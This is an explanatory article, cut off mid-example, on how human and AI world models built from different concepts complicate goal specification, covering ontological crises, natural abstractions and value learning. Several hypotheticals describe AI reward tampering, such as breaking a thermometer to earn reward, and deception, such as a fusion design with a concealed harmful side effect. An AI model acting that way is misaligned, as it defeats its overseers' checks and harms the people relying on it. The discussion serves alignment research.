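# Aligning human and machine world models that use different concepts

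## What does it mean for a person and a machine to model the world differently?

A world model is an agent's internal account of how its environment works, which it uses to predict and plan. People have world models, and many AI systems have something that can be called one. The two can be built from different concepts, which is called an ontology mismatch. For example, a machine could predict illness, weather or human behaviour at least as well as people do, using internal variables that match no human concept. This matters for AI safety because people write goals, questions and safety rules in human terms. If those terms match nothing in the machine's model, a goal or rule may have no clear meaning there, and people may be unable to check what the machine believes.

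The idea of a world model comes from both psychology and computing. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In AI, the survey *World Models* (2026) connects the modern term with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Such a system can learn both how to act and how the world changes in response. *WoW* (2025), a paper on models that learn through physical interaction, writes this change as a function. In outline, s′ = f(s, a), where f predicts the next state s′ from the present state s and an action a.

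Accurate prediction alone does not show that a system has a model inside it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Their test is whether a simple function can compute a simplified picture of the world from a network's internal state. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, and the simplified picture is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because almost any network would pass if the function could be arbitrarily complex. For messy real-world cases, where nobody can describe the world mathematically, one option they suggest is to accept only pictures of the world that a person could describe. Applied that way, the test can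 find human-like world models, but it would miss a network that sorted its world into categories no person could describe, however good its model was.

### A doctor and a machine

An observable is a quantity that both agents can measure, such as a camera image or an instrument reading. A latent variable, or latent, is a non-observable quantity that a model includes to explain the observables. A generative model is a probability distribution over latents and observables. It gives the probability of each set of latent values, and the probability of each reading given those values. An agent's ontology is the set of things, properties and latents that its world model uses to describe the world.

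Suppose a doctor and a machine have the same patient records: temperatures, blood tests, scans and, later, who recovered. The doctor explains the records with named diseases, while the machine models them using 200 unnamed numerical factors that emerged in training. The two give the same prognosis for every patient.

To see how that can happen, take a single reading, a shadow on a chest X-ray. The doctor holds that 10% of the patients have pneumonia, that 80% of those show a shadow, and that 5% of everyone else does too. She therefore expects a shadow in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of patients. The machine has no variable for pneumonia. Its factor 17 is low in 50% of patients, middling in 40% and high in 10%, and the chances of a shadow at those levels are 1%, 10% and 80%. It expects 0.005 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 12.5%. In general the probability of a reading x is a sum over the values λ of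 the latent:

P(x) = Σ P(λ) · P(x | λ)

The latent disappears in the summing, so quite different latents can leave the same total behind.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes the general case with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have generative models M_A and M_B. They agree on observables when P(X = x | M_A) = P(X = x | M_B) for every x. Because X stands for whole combinations of readings, this condition is much more demanding than a match on one percentage. Even so, Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's. The paper connects this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures.

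These differences matter because people care about more than readings. A doctor who lowers a fever wants the infection gone, and a thermometer that reads 37°C is only evidence of that. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives another example. To learn a person's preferences, an AI shows her pictures of two possible worlds, in one of which a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The pictures don't reveal the genocide, so she ranks the worlds about equally, although she would much prefer the one without it. Her preferences are about latents, and the latents in the two ontologies may not correspond.

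### Three kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch occurs when one model draws finer distinctions than the other. Suppose that the doctor's diagnosis of type 2 diabetes covers five distinct patterns in the machine's factors, and that each pattern falls wholly inside the diagnosis. Anyone who knows a patient's pattern can work out the diagnosis, but not the reverse. The doctor's instructions about diabetics therefore translate exactly into the machine's factors. When the machine reports a pattern, the doctor loses some detail but can still recognize it as type 2 diabetes. Human languages also differ like this. Wentworth mentions people who have seventeen notions of snow where others have one, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced his research project. He argues that the finer notions are still unambiguous.

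Translating between two ontologies is harder when they divide the world along different lines. Factor 41 might be high in half of the asthma patients, a third of those with heart failure and a few others. If the machine's other factors also cut across the diagnoses, a patient's diagnosis doesn't determine their factors, nor does any combination of factors determine the diagnosis. The instruction "Give every asthma patient an inhaler" then has no exact equivalent in the machine's terms. The closest approximation will miss some asthma patients and include some people without asthma, and it may do worse on patients unlike those in the old records.

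A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes two groups of people who could cross the same water but modelled the voyage differently, an example from a 1995 book by Hutchins. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage between two islands by imagining a third, the reference island, and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the reference island for an emergency harbour, even though it is sometimes wholly imaginary. The navigators had extreme difficulty working out what a bird's-eye map represented.

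A concept in one model may also have no counterpart in the other. Suppose factor 112 tracks a slow process that involves the gut, joints and skin together, and that medicine has no name for it. The doctor's prognoses are still right because she reaches the same odds through a dozen separate diagnoses. The machine may also lack one of the doctor's concepts. For example, her notion of a patient who has lost the will to live might match none of the 200 factors. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the historical parallel of the number zero, which some ancient cultures lacked, and suggested that an AI might invent concepts just as natural, with people today living in a "pre-0 culture" with respect to them.

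In practice, the boundaries between these cases aren't always clear. If the only faithful translation of "asthma" into the machine's factors had a billion terms, it would exist mathematically but be too long to use.

### Differences in information and in values

An ontology mismatch is different from one party knowing more. If the machine has seen a genetic test that the doctor has not, their prognoses will differ until she sees the result, but she already has the concepts to understand it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) illustrates this kind of disagreement with two people who run the same program in their heads, except that one parameter is 5 for one of them and 0.3 for the other. Their beliefs may differ on many subjects, but finding that one parameter is enough to fix the disagreement. When the doctor and the machine have the same records and make the same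 forecasts but use different concepts, there is no missing data to share and no parameter to correct.

A difference in world models is also distinct from a difference in values. A hospital administrator could agree with all of a doctor's diagnoses and forecasts but want to free beds when the doctor wants to prolong lives. They would understand each other and still disagree about what to do. The opposite case is the worrying one for AI. A machine built only to carry out the doctor's wishes could still treat the wrong people because its concept of "asthma" covers a different set of people than the doctor's does.

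Values and ontology are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions, because what people want affects which concepts they use. The same commenter who described the navigators gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, this would have let every owner forbid flights overhead. People wanted both land and fast travel, so the law changed what "ownership" covered. (An ontological crisis, in which an agent has replaced the ontology that defined its goal, is a harder version of the same problem.) If needs shape concepts this much, there is some reason to expect a machine with different needs to have different concepts, even if it learns from the same world.

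### Two expectations

Researchers disagree about how much mismatch to expect, and John Wentworth is near the end that expects little. He works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many different minds in the same environment will converge on largely the same concepts. He divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds, built in different ways, learn approximately the same summaries.

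Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time nearly everything an observer knew about the individual molecules is useless for predicting the gas. Only the quantities that the motion conserves remain useful: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien or a superintelligence would find that these few numbers summarise everything that still helps to predict the gas. The argument depends on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the design of the observer, so Wentworth hopes it will extend to minds unlike ours. *The Plan* acknowledges that much work remains. The theory is much more developed on which information a high-level description must contain than on how a mind would represent it or what laws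 would connect the variables.

The hypothesis allows some minds to lack concepts that others have. For example, a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never have needed a concept of snow. Wentworth claims that natural concepts are approximately discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so two minds that both have a concept in the right region have the same one. He says this is why people can learn what a word means from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell add that trained neural networks seem to contain a good deal of interpretable structure, and they describe convergence as "the default outcome to at least a large extent". They also say that no mathematical foundation yet guaranteed convergence, and their theory of natural latents is meant to provide one. The everyday evidence is suggestive but comes mostly from humans, who share a brain design, and from networks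 trained on human pictures and text.

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic, describes an AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" in item 33 of his 2022 *List of Lethalities*. He argues that the matrices of numbers in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are unreadable, and that even someone who could see past them would probably find little that translated into comprehensible human thinking.

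In a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky took a more graded view, in which divergence depends on the kind of concept. It would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected more divergence in concepts about actions and what can be done with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, so an AI with nothing like effort might have no such concept, or might have categories for how well a problem yields to seven kinds of method. He wrote that human values are heavily reflective in this sense, as is corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off.

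This narrows the dispute, since both men can accept a shared concept of the electron. The open question is whether the concepts that people most need an AI to have are like "electron" or like "easy to understand". Some readers sympathetic to Wentworth's project also doubt that these concepts are like "electron". One thought that "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history. A comment on *The Plan* makes the same objection about "love" and "humor". But Lucius Bushnaq argued that people use their stated values to model themselves, and that these self-models affect what they do. Representing those values would therefore help an AI predict people, much as knowing the right answer helps a teacher guess which mistakes a class will make.

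### What fails without translation

Wentworth's post describes what would follow if Yudkowsky is right. Wentworth calls the argument oversimplified, and he assumes an extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts would fit inside the machine. Full value alignment, meaning an AI that shares human values, would then be impossible. An AI also could not reliably follow instructions or do what its users mean, because it would have no robust representation of what their words mean. Corrigibility would be impossible too, unless the concept is so natural that it survives translation into a very alien ontology, which Wentworth describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. An AI whose goal was to keep humans around would preserve its own version of "humans", and might replace actual humans with something that takes fewer resources to run. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside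 networks, would yield rough correlations that break down in new situations.

Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world, and he gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being basically correct on this point. In his milder version of the argument, which he thinks is closer to what Yudkowsky really expects, a translation exists but is very long, so anyone trying to instil a human concept would need very high precision. If natural abstraction basically works, the translations are short and every item on the list becomes possible again. But Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even when a usable translation exists, and Wentworth agrees.

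### The AI that thinks in quantum fields

A commenter on the post found the worry puzzling. The commenter argued that language models can already talk and reason about people, and that a superhuman system would surely understand human concepts at least as well, so whether it acted on them would depend on its goals, not its ontology.

Wentworth answered with a toy case of an AI that models the entire world directly in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains the human ontology in the sense that it includes people, simulating every field in their bodies. But the AI doesn't use that ontology in its reasoning, so someone giving it a human goal would have to specify the goal at the level of quantum fields. The commenter replied that such an AI could adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can answer a school mechanics question without thinking about relativity. Wentworth asked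 why it would need to. To pass an exam, it could model the examiner as a physical system and work out which marks on the paper would lead that system to award points, without ever considering what the questions meant.

The commenter asked why anybody should mind if the AI performs as well as one that uses human concepts. On Wentworth's account, it matters because "as well" refers to the goal as the AI's own ontology expresses it. An AI told to optimise a company in a way that its owners would accept after much deliberation may have a very different notion of what the company is and what counts as acceptance. The commenter suggested that the AI could predict how a person would answer "does this count as the company?". Another participant granted that this works while there is a person to predict. Once the system acts where no overseer is present, "would she accept this?" becomes a hypothetical,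 and its meaning has to come from something inside the model. For example, the AI might have matched a philosopher's judgments in training by predicting sound waves in one region of the room where he sat. After he leaves, the same procedure still returns an output, but one that has nothing to do with philosophy. Whether a model reports what it knows or what a person would say is also central to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report facts that its overseers cannot check.

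The toy case shows that a system could predict people without thinking in their concepts, but not that such a system is likely. Nobody in the exchange expected a real AI to simulate the world field by field, which would take far too much computation. Wentworth said that he was playing devil's advocate and that his own best guess agreed with the commenter's. A machine with limited computing power has to summarise, and the hypothesis is about which summaries it will use.

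David Jilk, another commenter, argued that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours could not read our books or use our equations. It would have to rebuild science by slow experiment, and it would be poor at manipulating people it did not understand, so we would have decades to unplug it. This argument does not apply to the quantum-field AI, but only because that AI can compute everything from the bottom up. A machine with realistic computing power would probably acquire some human concepts along with the human knowledge that makes it dangerous. It could still share our concepts in chemistry but have none corresponding to "acceptable".

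## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is written in change?

An AI that starts out with human concepts may not keep them, because as it learns it will sometimes replace its world model with a better one. A goal written in the old model's terms may then refer to nothing in the new one. This is called an ontological crisis, and people have them too. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith. She had taken her goals from the Bible: to help the poor, to go to church every Sunday and to choose an occupation that the Bible approves of. She may still want to help the poor, but for another reason, such as common decency, and she may give up the other two goals.

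Pärnpuu credits the first definition of the problem to Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc considers an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent's utility function, which scores each state of the world by how desirable it is, covers only states described in terms of atoms. The agent can't compare its plans until it finds a way to translate that function into the terms of its new model.

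### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposes a way to do the translation for very small models, and tests it on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can try to move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two middle cells look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other cell has utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still stand at the right end or, less plausibly, one step short of it.

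Each model consists of hidden states and two kinds of table. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old ontology, O₀, has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new one, O₁, has T₁ and A₁. Both use the same actions and sensors.

The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones, because the agent will be considering new states and needs to evaluate them in terms of the old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond to a mixture of old ones. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, but it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

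De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. Suppose the agent wants to predict what moving right will do. It can use the new model directly. It can also translate its present state into old terms with φ, let the old model predict the move, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The closer these two predictions are, the better the maps. The same test applies in the other direction, and the models should also predict the same sensor readings. Altogether, the method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

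Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows his explanation in words.)

His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The best φ from ten runs was:

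| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle cell corresponds about equally to each of the old middle cells. The agent can now work out the utility of a new state s by averaging over the old states t that it maps to:

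U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

The fifth cell gets utility 1 and the others get 0, which is the intuitive answer. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the new second cell would get 1 and the middle cell 0.503.

The maps are not perfect. In the new model, moving right from the second cell always leads to the third. If the agent predicts the same move by way of the old model, it gives the third cell a probability of only 28% and the fourth about 72%. Translating the new middle cell into old terms and back returns the same cell with a probability of only 27.6%. These errors do no harm here because the goal concerns only the right end.

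De Blanc gives no example in which his method picks a wrong goal, but he calls it ad hoc and lists its limits. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. The search also found several local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, so a single run may return a poor map. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the two models use time steps of different lengths.

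Another limit of the formula is that it compares models only by how their states change and what the sensors show. Suppose the agent wants a coin in a sealed box to lie heads up, and nothing the agent sees or does depends on the coin. A map that matches heads with heads scores exactly as well as one that matches heads with tails, so the method can't determine which side the goal was about.

De Blanc imagines programmers writing a utility function for one ontology and automatically translating it into all the others before they turn the agent on. They would need to know in advance which ontologies the agent might adopt. Pärnpuu thinks the problem becomes serious when they don't know this. For example, a program for analysing genes might discover something more basic than genes that its programmers had never heard of.

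### The diamond maximiser

A well-known thought experiment asks how to build an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. Unlike human values, diamond has a short definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The thought experiment also gives the AI unlimited computing power and assumes that the AI knows how the world it models produces its camera images. The remaining difficulty, which researchers call ontology identification, is to connect "carbon" in the goal with something in the AI's model.

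The connection can fail because the programmers don't know where the AI's model represents carbon. They could show it graphite and diamonds and see which internal variables respond, but if the AI later reorganises its model to save computation, they will have to start again. The connection can also fail because the physics in the definition turns out to be wrong.

A goal written in terms of incorrect physics can cause trouble. Suppose programmers in 1910 know about atoms but not about protons and neutrons. They build an AI to maximize diamond, with a utility function that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the AI can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. It then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. We would like it to conclude that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons in the nucleus, but no universe it can consider contains protons.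 The simplest explanation it can consider is probably that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in our universe as a result.

Letting the AI consider other kinds of universe doesn't help if its utility function returns zero wherever it finds no basic carbon atoms. The AI might be 99.9999% sure that its world is quantum, but every action scores zero if it is. The AI would therefore choose between actions based entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that the world isn't quantum, despite knowing the right physics.

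A real AI would probably have this problem long before it discovered new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it.

The most direct remedy is to look in the new model for whatever plays the old concept's role. For example, if the old model described carbon atoms as the things that form four bonds and make up a certain hard, sparkling substance, atoms with six protons fit that description in the new model. One version gives the AI a model with several levels. The goal refers to "diamond" at the high level, and the AI works out again what diamonds consist of whenever it revises the level below. The AI still needs a rule for choosing when more than one candidate fits.

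Programmers could also define diamond as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures. But the light, the stone and the geological pressure that formed the stone all helped to cause each picture. Pictures taken in many different conditions might rule out some of these causes. Another proposal is for the AI to ask its programmers whenever it is unsure what its goal refers to. That works only if it can still identify them. If its definition of "programmer" also depends on indivisible atoms, the discovery that atoms can be divided would leave it both unsure of its goal and unable to identify the people it needs to ask.

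*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of translation between a person's ontology and an AI's. Each ontology is a function that describes what happens with a list of numbers, λ for the person and λ̂ for the AI. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ for which Ψ(λ̂) = λ, so each of the person's numbers is a fixed weighted sum of the AI's. If such a Ψ exists, which the definition doesn't guarantee, any goal that is a weighted sum of the person's numbers is also a weighted sum of the AI's.

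Sometimes the old concept was mistaken, and there is nothing to translate it into. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* compares this to answering someone whose questions rest on an inaccurate picture of the world. One can keep translating the answers into that picture, or at some point redirect the questions to things that do exist. Redirecting takes a lot of explanation, because the person doesn't yet have good concepts for the things they really care about.

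Even a good translation can leave part of a goal undecided. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same kinds of bonds. The 1910 definition of diamond doesn't settle whether carbon-14 can make one, because its writers didn't know about neutrons. The choice seems arbitrary for diamonds, but similar choices about people aren't arbitrary. Someone who had met only humans and rocks would have a sharp concept of a person. After she discovered chimpanzees, she would have to decide how much it matters that they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Comparing the structure of her old and new models won't settle that, because it depends on her values.

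Pärnpuu therefore treats ontology identification as a group of problems that need different solutions. Some are simple reductions, in which each old object consists of particular new ones. In others, the two theories may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The context can also change while the level of detail stays the same. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. And some goals lose their object, as when a man asks a machine to find his sister and the machine learns that he has none.

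### The pointers problem

Human goals have this problem from the start, because people's models of the world can also be wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. But "ghost" is a latent variable in her model, and nothing in the world corresponds to it.

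Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An answer seems to exist for some latents, such as trees, which are a recurring pattern. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps predict others. There is probably no answer for ghosts and perpetual motion machines. Without a solution, an AI meant to help someone has no good choice of model. If it uses the person's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever hers are, and if it uses its own, that model may not include the things she cares about.

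One response is to have the AI start from the person's beliefs and ways of reasoning as well as her goals. If she has good reason to trust the AI's discoveries, her own reasoning would lead the AI to accept them too. People have often found out that something they valued doesn't exist, and the AI could learn how they would want it to handle such cases. This approach avoids imposing a matching rule from outside. However, people often reason badly, so the AI would have to distinguish the reasoning people endorse from the reasoning they actually do.

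Rewarding an AI for observables instead of latents avoids an ontological crisis, because the possible sensor readings stay the same when the AI changes its model. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises the signal it receives through a reward channel. He finds this approach unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

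For example, suppose a doctor rewards a machine whenever a patient's thermometer reads 37°C. Antibiotics produce that reading within a week in 80% of patients. A thermometer stuck at 37°C produces it in all of them. The reward depends on the reading alone, so it is the same for a healthy patient and a broken thermometer, and a machine that maximises it will break the thermometer if it can. Adding a blood test gives the machine a second instrument to interfere with. (The best-known scenario in research on eliciting latent knowledge, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault, has the same structure.)

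Asking people to judge the results has a similar weakness, because their judgments depend on what they see. In Wentworth's hidden-genocide example, the person might rank low the few worlds whose pictures include mass graves, most likely in news reports. The AI could then learn that she objects to mass graves in the news, and prefer worlds where the killing goes unreported. Wentworth also considers having her rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. She would then have to predict all the consequences using an accurate model, and the actions would have to make sense in that model. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

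Watching what people do also won't reveal everything they care about. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger on another continent, but if nothing she does affects the stranger, her choices won't show it.

### Learning values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a common way to learn values from behaviour. The learner watches someone act, assumes that she is pursuing her goals more or less optimally, and works out which rewards would explain her actions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) showed how this can go wrong when the learner assumes that the person sees the situation as it does. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked,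 so she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she does know concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

In the standard method, the probability that Alice has rewards R, given her route ζ, is proportional to P(ζ | R) · P(R). The method calculates P(ζ | R) as though she planned her route with T, the true account of what each action does. Rane and colleagues add her construal T̃, a simplified account of what actions do, and infer it together with her rewards:

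P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Alice goes to her favourite place 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. On one trip both places are in the open, and she chooses the bakery. On two other trips the bakery is in the courtyard, and she gets fast food. Two learners start with even odds on which place she prefers. The first assumes she knows about the unlocked building and ends up 95% sure that she prefers fast food. The second starts with even odds on whether she knows and ends up 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

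Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the difference in performance between a learner that ignores construals and one that models them:

difference ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. The last term is the largest disagreement between the true and imagined effects of any action, and it can't exceed 2. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, but it is only an upper bound on the loss. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and Alice mistakes an open door for a locked one. The formula gives a limit of 180, although no two policies could differ in value by more than 20.

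Simulations provide better evidence that the loss occurs. The researchers turned the city into grids containing 3 × 3 blocks. Most squares in a block are impassable, but walkers can pass through lighter squares called notches. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but didn't understand notches, so she could reach the pink goal in only one of three grids. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the learner that also inferred her construal identified her preference correctly. When walkers did understand notches, the two learners performed about equally well.

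The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people, who judged the walker's preference correctly 98–99% of the time in three of the four scenarios and 70% of the time in the hard one. Their judgments correlated at 0.970 with the construal learner's and 0.757 with the standard learner's, but correlations across only four scenarios are weak evidence. The 70% is more informative, because the standard learner got that scenario completely wrong. However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the result shows that people can use this information but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

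The mismatch in these experiments is also mild. Alice's model and the learner's both contain squares, blocks and goals, and differ only in which squares she can enter. The researchers wrote both of the construals the learner could choose from, and they acknowledge that such a simple hard-coded model would not be enough in the real world. If the learner's latents cut across Alice's concepts, it might not be able to represent her construal at all.

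Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied richer situations. In their model, a driver pays attention to only some of the objects on the road. She weighs how much each one helps her plan against the effort of keeping it in mind, but her habits also affect what she notices. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would notice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer their habits from their driving. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is bad enough that drivers usually pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving provides less evidence of those habits. The learner was given the drivers' rewards and had to infer only the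 habits. Rane and colleagues' harder task, inferring concepts and values together, remains untested at this scale.

Knowing how someone sees a situation may still not be enough to learn her values. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Miriam gets vaccinated and expects the vaccine to keep her free of flu. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that she values vaccination, but it doesn't represent her expectation, so it can't infer that she values being free of flu. Confusing means with ends in this way can lead to bad decisions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one simple example, that a standard learner mixes the two together, and that the policy that scores best by what it learned earns −1 by the person's true standard.

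### Do language models have this problem?

De Blanc's agent has an explicit list of states with a utility for each. Language models don't, since they learn from human text and nobody writes a utility function over their internal variables. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that the problem has gone away because people can now convey to a computer what our words mean and what we actually prefer, which nobody could do ten years earlier. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) is more cautious. It treats shared representations as a precondition for aligning values, and holds that the usual methods of training on human preferences work where people and the AI already share representations.

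The optimistic reply is largely right for ordinary requests. Someone who wants diamonds can ask for diamonds without first finding the model's variable for carbon, because a model that has read chemistry textbooks already knows about protons and isotopes. The model's concepts may still match ours only roughly in places. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports that some language models conflate moral, grammatical and economic good.

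An AI can also understand a request without having it as a goal. Suppose an AI's training rewards it whenever a woman presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what she means and still give her a design with a side effect she won't notice until after she has pressed the button. Its reward depended on an observable event, the button press, just as the thermometer reward depended on an observable.

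*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) considers what happens if a language model becomes far more capable than people. It starts from the theory that a language model can imitate many characters, and that later training selects a helpful one. On this view, the model's values are a pointer to a roughly human character. That works well today, but a superintelligent model would need concepts that no character in its training data had. The author uses invented words to stand for such concepts, asking what a virtuous 2026 version of the AI model Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". People would also have to carry their values into new world models as they became more intelligent, but the author worries that reinforcement learning would do this differently from human learning and reflection, and so arrive at different values. The author also doubts that theorems about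 natural latents would help, because a superintelligence would have a stronger predictive model than ours.

Commenters on the post disagreed. One pointed out that humans who became superintelligent would have no kind, superintelligent example to follow either. Another expected a model's motives to persist as it became more capable, so bad behaviour in a superintelligence would reveal an earlier flaw. If so, the main task is to get the motives right while people can still check them.

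But persistent motives don't determine what a concept should cover in cases nobody had imagined, as with carbon-14 and chimpanzees. Such a shift would also be hard to notice in a language model. De Blanc's agent adopts a new ontology at an identifiable moment and can translate its goal before it acts. If a network's concepts change gradually during training, there is no such moment, and there is no written utility function to compare before and after. Its developers would need another way to find out whether "acceptable" still covers the same things.

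## Can perception match reality?

Philosophers have long doubted that two minds that seem to use a concept differently can check it against the world itself, because a person can only compare a perception with other perceptions. John Locke held in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that our ideas of shape, size and motion resemble qualities that objects really have, which he called primary qualities. He called colours, tastes and warmth secondary qualities, which an object has the power to produce in us though it contains nothing like them. One of his examples was that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other.

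Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space and time are forms that the human mind brings to experience, so even shape and motion belong to how things appear to us. He concluded that we can't know what things are like in themselves. People can still agree about the shape of a table because, on his account, all human experience has the same form.

Scientists who study perception usually assume something closer to Locke's view. They call a perception veridical if it depicts the world accurately, even if incompletely. Many expect evolution to have made perception veridical, because animals that saw the world accurately should have outlived those that didn't.

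### The interface theory

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reject the evolutionary argument. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself isn't blue or rectangular, and the icon's position doesn't show where the file is in memory. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and lets the user get things done. They argue that natural selection has likewise given us perceptions that guide action and hide the structure of the world, including our perceptions of space, time and physical objects as well as colour. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash accept that something in the world triggers the perception of a lion, but they think it almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion.

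A common example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles. Martínez recounts in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that the glass is about the same shiny brown as the female's wing cases. Hoffman's side concludes that the males never perceived females accurately and instead relied on a shortcut that worked until people started leaving bottles about.

A frog that lays eggs in salty pools illustrates how selection could favour such shortcuts. The frog comes from *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), but the numbers here are invented. Eggs need moderately salty water. Salinity has six levels, and the payoffs for laying eggs at levels 1 to 6 are 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0. The frog finds two pools, each equally likely to be at any level, and chooses one. She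 has only two percepts, or ways a pool can look to her.

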